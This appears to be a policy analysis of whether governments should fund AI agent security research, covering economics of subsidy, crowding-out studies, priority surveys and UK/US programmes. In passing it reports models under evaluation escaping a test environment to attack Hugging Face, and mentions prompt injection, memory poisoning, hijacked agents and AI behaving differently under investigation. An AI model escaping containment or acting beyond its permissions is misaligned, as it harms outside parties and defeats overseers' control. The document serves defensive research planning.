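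The America First Policy Institute likewise calls breakthroughs in AI reliability public goods that the private sector undersupplies, and proposes about $50m a year for research on how models work, how to control agents and how to harden them against attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* adds that progress is slow because competition pushes companies to put capability first, and because the problems are so hard that even a company that wants to solve them can fail. Philanthropists have tried to fill the gap, but their funds are limited. Wong and Saade's proposal for R Street is similar to these three.

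The free-rider problem remains even though the largest AI developers can afford the research. They now have annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, and a company with revenue of $20bn takes in about $50m every day. But a rich firm, like a poor one, loses £3m if it pays £4m to save £1m. Wealth does undermine a different argument for subsidy, that firms want to do the research but cannot raise the money.

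The incident behind the Americans for Responsible Innovation article is weaker support for subsidy than it seems. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models under evaluation had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI ran the evaluation and controlled the environment, so it could have prevented the attack, and a grant to somebody else would not have obliged it to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that no line of code was at fault, and that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to predict such behaviour. That argument supports research on why models behave this way, but the incident provides little evidence about hijacking, since no outsider had taken control of the models.

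Whether public funding is justified also depends on its terms. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies contribute model access and computing credits in return for early access to results and shared intellectual property. The companies would keep full commercial rights, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. These terms would make companies more willing to join, but a firm outside the consortium might get nothing. In that case, public money would have paid for a test suite that mainly serves the consortium's members, and the public-good argument would no longer justify the funding.

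### Evaluation as scientific infrastructure

A narrower position is that governments should fund tests of AI systems as they fund measurement standards. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the argument as a model. Let *I* be the money invested in a benchmark, *C* the cost of that investment, *B* the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its scores separate better systems from worse ones, and *V* the value of that validity to society. Society does best when investment continues until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

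*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

A private producer receives only a fraction *α* of the benefit, so it stops where

*α* · *V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

Because *α* is less than 1, the private producer invests too little. For the test suite, *α* is 0.1 for a single firm and 0.5 for a consortium of five. The consortium can cover the £4m but still rejects the extension to memory poisoning.

Esposito and Zhang add that benchmarks become less useful over time. Models learn to solve the easier items, and developers tune their systems to the known ones. A suite of attacks has the same problem once vendors have trained their agents to resist everything in it. The £4m therefore pays for a first version, and if the funder doesn't also budget for replacements, every product will soon pass the test.

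They also argue that a company whose sales depend on a benchmark score has reason to influence what the benchmark measures, and that the incentive grows with the stakes. This is a reason for public funding even where a large firm would be willing to build the benchmark alone. If firm C paid for the standard test of memory stores, it could leave out the attacks that its own store handles badly.

The model shows the direction of the error but not its size. Esposito and Zhang leave the real value of *α* as an open question, and if it is close to 1 in some field, the case for subsidizing that field is weak. They also argue that companies duplicate one another's testing at enormous total cost, but they do not measure that cost. An official could learn more about it by asking ten vendors what they spent on tests last year.

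### The case for research led by industry

The opposing view starts from Anthropic's claim that the market broadly favours better security. Kraprayoon concedes part of this, noting that companies need security solutions in order to sell to regulated industries and business customers. Companies also have the models, logs and engineers, and can put a finding into a product within weeks. A firm spending its own money has good reason to drop a failing project that a grant holder might have reason to finish. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, could run joint work.

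The case for industry leadership is strong for research whose benefits customers can see and pay for. If a bank refuses to buy an agent without logs, the vendor has a reason to develop better logging. But the bank's demands don't encourage the vendor to study how the bank's agent interacts with a stranger's agent, because the bank can't tell whether the vendor has done so and the stranger isn't a customer. Industry leadership also leaves the problem of control unsolved unless someone outside the companies chooses the tests.

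### Liability, mandates or a levy

Other proposals would make developers bear the cost. A subsidy pays companies to reduce a danger their own products create, while liability gives them a reason to reduce it at their own expense and to find the cheapest way to do so. Mallah takes this view for the Future of Life Institute.

Liability works best against a harm that someone already knows how to prevent. If firm A neglects to ask for approval of unusual orders, the prospect of paying for the loss may persuade it to start. But liability cannot make firm A use a reliable method for tracing memory entries before one exists. Firm A might fund a search for such a method, but free riding would again be a problem because its competitors could copy the result.

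The America First Policy Institute favours mandates as well as research money. It suggests that minimum security standards could be in force for all large AI developers within months of Congress passing a law. It also points out that a company that pays for strong controls on its internal agents may have less to spend on capabilities than its competitors, even if all of them would like better controls. A mandate would solve this problem better than a grant, because a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage. But the proposed standards apply to large developers and cover such things as data centres, staff, training data and audits before release. In the purchasing example, they might bind firm B but not the firms that supply the memory store and the email connector.

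A levy would raise money for research from the firms that benefit. If each of the ten firms had to pay £0.4m, the suite would be built, every firm would still gain £0.6m, and none could opt out. Britain already does this for gambling: operators have paid a statutory levy since April 2025, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. None of the three American groups proposes a levy on AI developers, though the contributions of model access and computing credits that Kraprayoon proposes come close to a voluntary levy in kind. But a levy needs legislation, foreign vendors may escape it, a flat charge falls hardest on small firms, and companies that pay may demand a say in what the money buys. Basing the charge on revenue and having an independent body spend the money would deal with the last two problems.

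Liability and mandates are suited to cases where companies fail to use known remedies. A levy addresses the complaint that taxpayers should not support a rich industry, but someone must still decide which research to fund and judge whether companies would have done it anyway.

### Does public money displace private research?

Economists say public money "crowds out" private research when companies cut their own spending in response, and "crowds it in" when they spend more. Simply comparing subsidised and unsubsidised industries can be misleading, because governments may choose industries that are already growing or in trouble.

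Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and these swings affect aerospace far more than textiles. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used this difference to isolate changes in public research funding that had little to do with an industry's own prospects. They did so by predicting each industry's public funding from its country's total defence research budget and industry shares based on US and French data. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009.

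Moretti and colleagues found in international data that a 10% increase in public funding led to about 5% more privately funded research the following year. Their preferred elasticity was 0.518, with a standard error of 0.204, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.9. A second analysis, of some 12,500 French firms, found an elasticity of 0.119, with a plausible range that just includes zero. In the international data, the extra research also raised productivity, which suggests that firms had not simply relabelled other spending as research.

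The conversion into money needs care. At average values, the international estimate implies $6 of extra private research for each public dollar, and the French one implies €0.85 for each euro. In US aerospace, however, the same international elasticity gives $1.9bn of private research from $3bn of defence funding, or about 64 cents per dollar. The reason is that

extra private money per public dollar = elasticity × (private research ÷ public research)

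and government pays for an unusually large share of aerospace research. If companies spent £2bn on agent security and the government £20m, the formula would promise £52 for every public pound. That is an absurd forecast, and it shows why nobody should apply the elasticity to an industry where public funding is tiny.

Results from other programmes are mixed. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, studied a Czech subsidy scheme by comparing firms just above the funding cut-off with firms just below it (a regression discontinuity design). In small and medium-sized firms, one unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.5 units of additional research spending, and the effect lasted after the projects ended. Bajgar and Srholec found no evidence of positive effects in large firms, and the difference appears to come from how hard it is for a firm to finance research. A report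 on the same scheme from the Czech research institute IDEA at CERGE-EI (2023) found that in large firms public money seemed to replace private money while the project ran.

Reviews of many studies also give only moderate support to subsidies. According to the Enterprise Research Centre, early studies often found that subsidies displaced private research, while later ones typically find that they stimulate it. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined 52 studies and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. It rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private research, but found no evidence that they add substantially to it. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that about 40 to 45% of the estimates in existing reviews show no extra private research or show displacement.

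British estimates look higher. The UK government's *Private Sector R&D Investment Policies* (2025) cites work by Oxford Economics in which £1 of public research brings £0.41 to £0.74 of private research in the same year and £1.96 to £2.34 in the long run. The long-run range deserves caution because the review also gives a long-run "leverage rate" of 1.01 to 1.32 and does not explain how to convert one to the other.

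### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public money might attract private money: it relaxes limits on borrowing, covers fixed costs such as laboratories, and produces knowledge that other firms can build on. The first reason hardly applies to a leading AI developer with revenues in the tens of billions. The Czech results for large firms are the better guide for such a company, although a large Czech manufacturer is still very different. A start-up that sells memory stores may be closer to the small Czech firms.

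Ugur and Trushin cite two studies in which a subsidy was more likely to displace a firm's own research spending when it made up a very small or a very large share of the total. A £1m grant to a leading AI developer would be an extremely small share, which also suggests a higher risk of displacement.

Public funding could displace existing work if skilled staff are scarce, even when money is plentiful. If a grant pays a university to hire engineers away from a company's security team, it may only move the work. Moretti and colleagues found signs that public research funding raised the number of researchers more than their wages, but their stronger statistical method was too imprecise to confirm this in the international data. For AI testing, Esposito and Zhang report that experts on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter.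 Their figures come from micro1, which supplies such experts and so has an interest in the conclusion, but they are consistent with a real shortage. Training new researchers would avoid some of this problem.

Most of the evidence also concerns money spent inside companies, whereas shared security research would often take place in universities and public laboratories. When Moretti and colleagues added public funding for such institutions to their analysis, it had no significant effect on companies' own research. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the US National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But drug companies have a reason to add their own money because they can patent what they develop from public science, while a vendor that uses a public list of attacks has much less to patent.

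A shared test suite may even be meant to reduce private spending. The ten firms stop spending £10m on duplicate tests once the £4m suite exists. A displacement study would record £2.50 of private money lost for every public pound, although the same testing now costs £6m less. Something similar may have happened in Germany. The UK government review reports that support for collaboration there reduced firms' research spending, probably because they received free resources. An official should therefore ask what useful knowledge the grant would add, and treat changes in company budgets as only part of the answer.

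### A test of additionality

Additionality is the research that happens because of public money and would not have happened without it. An official can estimate its value for a proposal as

additional benefit per £1 = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) ÷ *G*

where *G* is the grant, *B*₁ the expected benefit to everyone who could use the result if the grant goes ahead, and *B*₀ the expected benefit if the official refuses.

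Applicants have more reason to understate *B*₀ than any other figure. To estimate it, the official writes a short account of who would do the work over the next two years without the grant, when they would do it, and who could use it. Good evidence includes product plans, security clauses in customers' contracts, last year's testing budget and a competitor's opinion. If the grant would draw staff away from other security research, *B*₀ should also include the value of that lost work.

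If no consortium is expected to build the test suite, the result is (£10m − £0) ÷ £4m, or £2.50. If the official estimates a 60% chance that five firms would build the suite and open it to all, *B*₀ is £6m, the result falls to £1, and the grant only breaks even. The £4m the firms would save does not count as a benefit, because taxpayers would pay it instead.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the test separates three proposals.

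| Proposal | *G* | *B*₁ | *B*₀ | Additional benefit per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests its own assistant before launch | £0.5m | £2m | £1.8m | £0.40 |
| A benchmark compares several vendors' memory stores | £4m | £10m | £2m | £2.00 |
| A study observes several suppliers' agents interacting | £2m | £5m | £0.2m | £2.40 |

Firm A would test its assistant anyway, because large customers ask for the results and a hijacking soon after launch would be expensive. The grant would only make the test slightly more thorough. The official should refuse, or offer a much smaller sum for the part that others could use, such as publishing the attacks and the test software. If firm A is a start-up that cannot finance the test, the Czech evidence suggests a subsidy could do some good, but the firm would do better to apply to a general scheme for small firms.

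The memory benchmark is a closer decision. Yang and colleagues have already published MemoryDojo and tested five memory systems with it, so the applicants must show what theirs would add, such as new attacks, more vendors or regular renewal. The table includes only the value of that addition. Assuming a 40% chance that five vendors would otherwise build a private version worth £5m to them, *B*₀ is £2m. Vendors are unlikely to publish a comparison in which they do badly, so the public version would add independence as well as wider access. The official could fund it on condition that the vendors pay part of the cost and have no vote on which attacks it includes.

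The study of interacting agents has the least chance of private funding. No supplier sees more than its own agent's side of an ordering spiral, and none would clearly be liable for one. But a project can also lack private backers because it is a bad idea, so a low *B*₀ is not enough to justify a grant. The £5m in the table represents a one-in-ten chance of a result worth £50m. If the chance were one in thirty, the expected benefit would be less than the grant. The suppliers might also refuse to cooperate, in which case the researchers could study only imitations of their agents. The official could first release £0.2m for the researchers to secure access to agents from at least three suppliers and show that a spiral can occur under realistic trading rules. The official would then pay the remaining £1.8m only if they had done both.

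## Setting the research priorities

A funder can apply the additionality test only to the proposals it receives, which depend on what it asked for. If a call used only Wong and Saade's broad headings, such as adversarial testing, applicants could propose almost anything, and reviewers would have no common measure for comparing the proposals. To write a narrower call, an official chooses one kind of agent failure, works out what nobody yet knows about preventing it, and describes which results would count as success or failure for a project.

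Six recent exercises can help governments choose priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to score technical areas. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a workshop and a scoring formula. CAISI published a request for information that anyone could answer. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research in the United States, asked for an expert meeting in April 2026. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) is the programme for that meeting. The following month, scientists and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held the same month.

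| Exercise | Method | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Survey on 105 areas | 53 of 515 invited researchers | Ranking |
| Gekker and colleagues | Interviews, workshop, scoring | 5 interviewees, 14 at the workshop, 7 scorers of effort | Two top-ten lists |
| CAISI | Open written consultation | Companies, trade groups, academics and others | Themes, unranked |
| National Academies | Panels and open discussion | Invited experts and an audience | Topics on an agenda |
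| Singapore meeting | Draft revised until participants broadly agreed | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Unranked list |
| NIST incident workshop | Talks, panels and group sessions | More than 400 people | Gaps and planned guidance |

### Important problems that $10m may not solve

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10m of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They then calculated

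promise = average importance × average tractability

so the highest possible score was 25. Forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow came first, with 21.25. Several areas closer to agent security also did well, but others scored high on importance and low on tractability. The number of people who gave each rating is in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
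| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 |

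Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and models while they are in use. Like most of the areas with a large gap between the two scores, it is security engineering, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to need larger programmes lasting several years. They recommend spending less than $10m on evaluations, oversight tools and multi-agent test environments in the first two years, and more than $10m on infrastructure security in years two to five. Research in an area with a low tractability score could therefore still succeed with enough funding. The low score should discourage a funder with $2m, but a funder with $100m may find the area attractive because smaller funders will probably leave it alone.

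Gekker and colleagues found a similar conflict between importance and ease. Their team drew up about 60 possible projects after five interviews, and the workshop participants added more. The participants scored each project's importance, seven other experts scored the effort it would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts of a suitable scale. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

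Effort included coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. The two published lists have little in common:

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | Hub for AI security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
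| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | Incident response playbooks | 1.00 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk management framework for agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Threat models of AI attacking its host | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Information and incident sharing | 0.59 |
| 7 | Auditing protocols | 36.83 | Security standards | 0.54 |
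| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of effects on society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Formal verification of security | 35.20 | Standard taxonomy | 0.51 |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | Government background checks | 0.48 |

Only information sharing and the risk management framework for agents are on both lists. Auditing protocols scored 1.74 on cost-effectiveness, which would have ranked them second, but Gekker and colleagues left them off that list. Several entries, such as deterrence and background checks, are mainly policies, and a research grant could contribute little to them.

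Permission frameworks, which set and enforce what an agent may do, ranked third on importance but scored only 0.03 on cost-effectiveness. The resource hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness even though its importance score was 8.75. The scores imply that effort × (existing efforts + 1) was about 4 for the hub and roughly 1,500 for permission frameworks.

The formula includes a crude allowance for additionality. If nine projects already address a problem, it credits a tenth project with one tenth of the value. But nine companies may each have built permission controls that work only with their own agents, and a tenth project that made those controls work together could be worth more than any of the nine. An official should check what the existing projects do before refusing to fund another because there are already many.

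### How far to trust the scores

Both rankings depend on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, which received a perfect score. Multi-agent security would have risen from eighth place to sixth if one of the six people who rated its tractability had given it one more point. Oversight and monitoring would stay fourth even if any one of its nine tractability ratings were a point lower. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking for lack of ratings, and they describe the results as directional.

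The workshop scores are even more sensitive to individual votes, because Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They did this to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, but it makes a 5 count ten times as much as a 4. Permission frameworks scored 46.00, which twelve raters would produce if five gave a 5, five gave a 4 and two gave a 3. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the score would have been 38.5, and permission frameworks would have tied for fifth place.

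Most of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited to take their survey had written papers in the areas on the list, and respondents chose which areas to rate, so many probably scored their own field. Only one respondent named government as a primary affiliation. The finding that 52 of the 53 respondents saw at least one area as both important and tractable should therefore encourage funders less than O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Kraprayoon, whose memo argued for government investment in this research, also co-wrote the survey, so the memo and the survey are not independent evidence.

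Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them have a commercial interest in what they recommend. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing to AI developers and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another co-author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents and could gain from work on permissions and risk management. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The research institute RAND, whose staff co-wrote the paper, had independent reviewers look for bias in the method and the recommendations.

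The workshop participants gave the importance scores, which limited the organisers' ability to favour their own products. But the organisers wrote the first list of projects and later merged some of the entries. A funder should look for support elsewhere before acting on the high ranking of red-teaming specifications, which Irregular is well placed to sell. The other exercises do support giving priority to permission frameworks.

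Merging also affected the ranking of information sharing, which came second. Gekker and colleagues combined three projects: government sharing of threat intelligence with AI developers (46.75), an organisation for sharing information across industry and government (37.89), and protocols for incident reports (32.50). The second-place rank comes from the first project, which would do little for a manufacturer that wants to warn others about a poisoned memory. A funder calling for proposals on "information sharing" would have to specify who should share what with whom.

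### What companies and practitioners asked for

CAISI consulted people who build and use agents, but research was not the consultation's main subject. CAISI asked where research should focus and where government collaboration was most urgent. Neither question was among the nine it told busy respondents to answer first. Wallsten and Oh Lam list at least eight respondents that addressed the research question specifically, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Many others answered that part of the request in general terms.

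Riggs and colleagues' official analysis of the consultation, NIST AI 800-5, found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Its abstract gives guidance, information sharing and standards as examples of what commenters wanted from government. The consultation therefore supports a public role more clearly than it supports any particular research budget.

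Individual filers made more specific requests. The Frontier Model Forum asked for research and guidance on agents' access to tools, interaction between agents, and resistance to prompt injection. Trade groups asked for research on managing the verification of agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filers generally saw indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and that two policy groups cited attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. Google wanted benchmarks for agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Princeton researchers argued for reliability tests, because critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

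Companies also tended to recommend what they sell. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which registers internet domains, proposed a naming service for agents based on domains. They may be right, since a company often knows most about the problem its product addresses. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the firm whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage. Funders can avoid giving one firm this advantage if their call for research describes the result they want and leaves the design to applicants.

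Academics have interests as well, since they gain if a problem needs new science, whereas companies gain if they can keep their existing procedures. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Computing Community Consortium, writes that securing agents is in many ways fundamentally different from earlier cybersecurity problems. The most common position in the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam read was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. The analysis by Riggs and colleagues lies between these two positions.

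The NIST incident workshop drew attention to what happens after an attack. ExecutiveGov reports that participants thought conventional monitoring was likely to miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several connected services, so responders may have to withdraw its credentials and permissions instead. Incidents are also hard to investigate because an AI system can behave differently when investigators try to reproduce them.

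NIST is already working on some of these gaps. It plans guidance on incidents involving agents and will examine how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and two security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices cover incidents during the training and evaluation of models, but not those involving an assistant that a company already uses. An official should check such plans before writing a call for proposals, or the programme may pay for guidance that another agency is about to publish.

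### Where the lists agree and conflict

Limits on what an agent may do are the most widely shared priority. Permission frameworks ranked third in importance in the workshop of Gekker and colleagues, and access control scored 4.75 in the survey. The Frontier Model Forum put access to tools first among its three subjects, the Singapore participants named least privilege as a founding principle, and the National Academies programme included access control and containment in its session on agents. The survey item is the weakest match because it belongs with items such as the security of model weights. Respondents may have been thinking of outsiders' access to the model rather than the agent's access to other systems.

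Support for monitoring is nearly as broad, and monitoring scored higher on tractability. Interactions between agents did well in the survey and appeared in the Frontier Model Forum's filing, and the Singapore participants considered them an open research problem. Neither of Gekker and colleagues' lists has a separate entry for these interactions, although the chapters on agents discuss them.

These six exercises were not independent, because some organisations took part in more than one. The Frontier Model Forum answered CAISI's request and also had a member on the steering committee in Singapore. NIST ran two of the exercises, and one of its staff sat on the National Academies' panel on agents. The other three panellists came from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and Practical Identity, with none from a university. The programme set aside 50 minutes for research priorities at the end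 of the second day, but it shows only what the organisers wanted to discuss, which may differ from what the experts concluded. The Singapore participants worked by consensus and could keep every item that nobody strongly opposed, so their list is little help to an official who can fund only one.

The sources disagree most about prompt injection. It was the main threat in the filings to CAISI and one of the Singapore priorities for agents, yet it has no entry of its own in the survey's top 15 or in either workshop list. This is probably because each group had a different kind of harm in mind. O'Brien and colleagues set a threshold of 100 deaths or $10bn, which a single fraudulent payment by the purchasing assistant could never reach. Gekker and colleagues concentrated on the most advanced AI systems and on threats such as theft by hostile states. The companies that wrote to CAISI were selling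 or using agents at the time. A programme meant to protect ordinary businesses should therefore give more weight to the filings, and one meant to protect national security should give more weight to the workshop.

Memory poisoning is not a top priority in any of the exercises. This is weak evidence that it matters less, because the survey closed in March 2025, before Dash et al. and Yang et al. published their work on it. Lists built from expert opinion will usually lag behind new problems. A funder can allow for this by reserving part of the budget for applications on subjects not named in the call.

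In February 2026, three weeks before the deadline for comments, NIST announced an initiative with the National Science Foundation that made research on agent security and identity one of three priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Early decisions like this are normal in government, but they mean that a consultation may do more to refine a priority than to set it.

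### A sample call on permissions

"Permission frameworks for agents" is too broad for a funding call, and its poor scores for ease are for the whole subject. The purchasing assistant example contains a smaller problem. Suppose the buyer lets the assistant spend up to £5,000 with approved suppliers, and the assistant passes the comparison of offers to a second agent from another vendor. The second agent needs to read the quotations but not to place orders or make payments.

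Each vendor can enforce limits inside its own product, but Anthropic's filing raises a question that remains open, which is what permissions a second agent inherits. A method that works across vendors requires several of them to cooperate, so it is less likely than an ordinary product feature to appear without public money. The official would still need to ask NIST and the identity vendors what they expect to deliver in the next two years.

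The call might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

The project will test whether a user's limits on spending, recipients and data can remain in force when one agent passes part of a task to an agent from another supplier, even if an attacker controls one of the agents. Within 18 months, the project will publish a specification, open-source software that connects agents from at least three unrelated suppliers, and 600 test tasks, of which the user's limits allow 300 and forbid 300. The project will have failed if an independent team in control of one agent completes any forbidden task, or if the agents, with the limits in force, complete fewer than 90% of the allowed tasks that they complete without the limits.

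This call would suit a project grant that ends after six months unless three suppliers have agreed to take part. Both conditions for failure are needed, because software could pass the first alone by blocking every action and the second alone by blocking nothing. Giving the testers control of an agent keeps the result from depending on how well this year's models resist prompt injection.

If none of the 300 forbidden tasks succeeds, the true success rate for similar, independent attempts is probably below 1%. The usual approximation for the 95% upper confidence limit is 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Real attackers do not choose their attempts at random, so the independent team should write the forbidden tasks and be free to change them after studying the software.

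A negative result would also be useful. If the limits held but the agents could complete only half of the allowed work, companies would have a reason not to let agents from different suppliers share tasks that involve spending. Some attacks would still work even if the result were positive. For example, a hijacked assistant could order overpriced brackets from an approved supplier for £4,900, and the order would pass every permission check.

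## Choosing between grants, competitions and research hubs

The sample call on permissions would suit a project grant because the work ends after 18 months. Tests for poisoned memories need to be repeated because vendors keep changing how their agents store and retrieve entries. A research hub, a permanent centre with its own staff and equipment that serves many organisations, is better placed to do this. A funder can also hold a competition, in which it sets a task and pays whoever does it best.

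Britain and the United States had programmes of all these kinds by late 2026. The main British funders are the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research. Their American counterparts are the National Science Foundation (NSF), NIST and DARPA, the defence department's agency for high-risk research. The last column of the table is a judgement based on each programme's stated aims and project titles.

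| Programme | Budget | Awards | Status in late 2026 | Share on agent security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI Systemic Safety grants | At most £4m | 20 of up to £200,000 | Closed | Small |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Closed | Part |
| UK AISI Alignment Project | Over £27m | Over 60 of up to £1m | Closed | Part |
| ARIA Scaling Trust | £49.8m, with £10m for a competition | £100,000 to £3m; nine teams in the first group | Open | Nearly all |
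| NSF call on agent protocols | No separate sum reported | Not reported | Issued in February 2026 | All |
| DARPA and NSF AI Forge | No total reported | Reportedly $750,000 to $3m | Second set of challenges published | Part |
| CAISI, including the AI Agent Standards Initiative | $10m a year | Mainly in-house work | No permanent leader | Part |
| NIST-MITRE AI centres | $20m | Two centres | Running | Very small |
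| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22m at launch | One centre with several partners | Running | Part |

### Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant programme paid for research on how AI affects the systems around it, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Such research could cover many sources of failure, and an agent with a poisoned memory is only one of them. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, planned about 20 exploratory grants, after which researchers could bid for larger ones. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that 20 projects received seed grants of up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4m. Its *Grants* page describes these projects as under way and mentions no larger follow-on awards.

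The Challenge Fund came closer to addressing the security of AI agents. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published by the UK government, lists priorities that include protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping people in control of AI systems that act on their own. The fund had £5m, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. It applied an additionality test, requiring applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money, but the institute's page does not explain how the institute checks this.

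The Alignment Project, the largest of the three, funds research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. The fund began with £15m in July 2025, and *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's site for it, now gives a total of over £27m for more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Applicants could study how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. This overlaps with agent security, because a control that prevents a misbehaving assistant from sending files to a stranger may also work on a hijacked one. But a project could qualify without considering an outside attacker, so counting the whole £27m as spending on agent security would greatly overstate that spending.

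The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to the project's site, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that had hired staff expecting the second round would have had to find the money elsewhere.

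### ARIA's mission and its competition

Of the British programmes, Scaling Trust best matches the gap between companies' products. ARIA wants tools that let agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust, and has divided the programme's £49.8m among fundamental research, tooling and a competition called the Arena. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists grants of up to £3m for projects of up to 18 months, and applicants need not provide matching funds.

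ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and mentions two teams working on theory. A University of Edinburgh project concerns security in protocols for multiple agents, and another team is automating the design of interaction protocols. Some of the money goes to physical systems, including watermarks in robots' movements. None of the seven tooling projects has agent memory in its title, so a funder worried about memory poisoning cannot assume that ARIA has covered it, even though the programme is about agents.

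The Arena will be a physical space in Britain where agents run small businesses, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses in them. An unplanned ordering spiral, like the one in the purchasing example, could arise there. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) set aside about £10m over three years to build and run the Arena, and tentatively planned prizes of £250,000 a quarter and £1m a season. It gave October 2026 as the launch date, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page now gives early 2027.

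With a competition, the funder does not have to guess which team will succeed, and people who would never write a grant application can enter. Competitions can also be cheap. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* ran for 30 days in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 for successful attacks on agents, which is less than the maximum Challenge Fund grant.

However, contestants bear their own costs until they win, which favours those with spare time and computing power. Contests are also poorly suited to slow attacks. The false account number in the purchasing example took five weeks to cause a loss, longer than the Gray Swan contest lasted, so organisers would have to simulate the passage of time to include such an attack. And once the prizes stop, nobody has a duty to turn the winning attacks into better defences.

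### American money for university research

In February 2026 the NSF invited proposals for secure protocols that agents from different organisations could use to work together. *NSF Encourages PESOSE Proposals Focused on AI Agent Protocols* (Jamison, 2026) lists the features the NSF wants, including identity checks, detailed access controls and records that would let an auditor trace a task from start to finish. These would address what an agent may do when another agent passes it a job. The call is part of a wider programme, Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE), and Jamison reports no separate sum for agents. An earlier NSF programme on open-source security awarded up to $12m to eight teams, or about $1.5m each.

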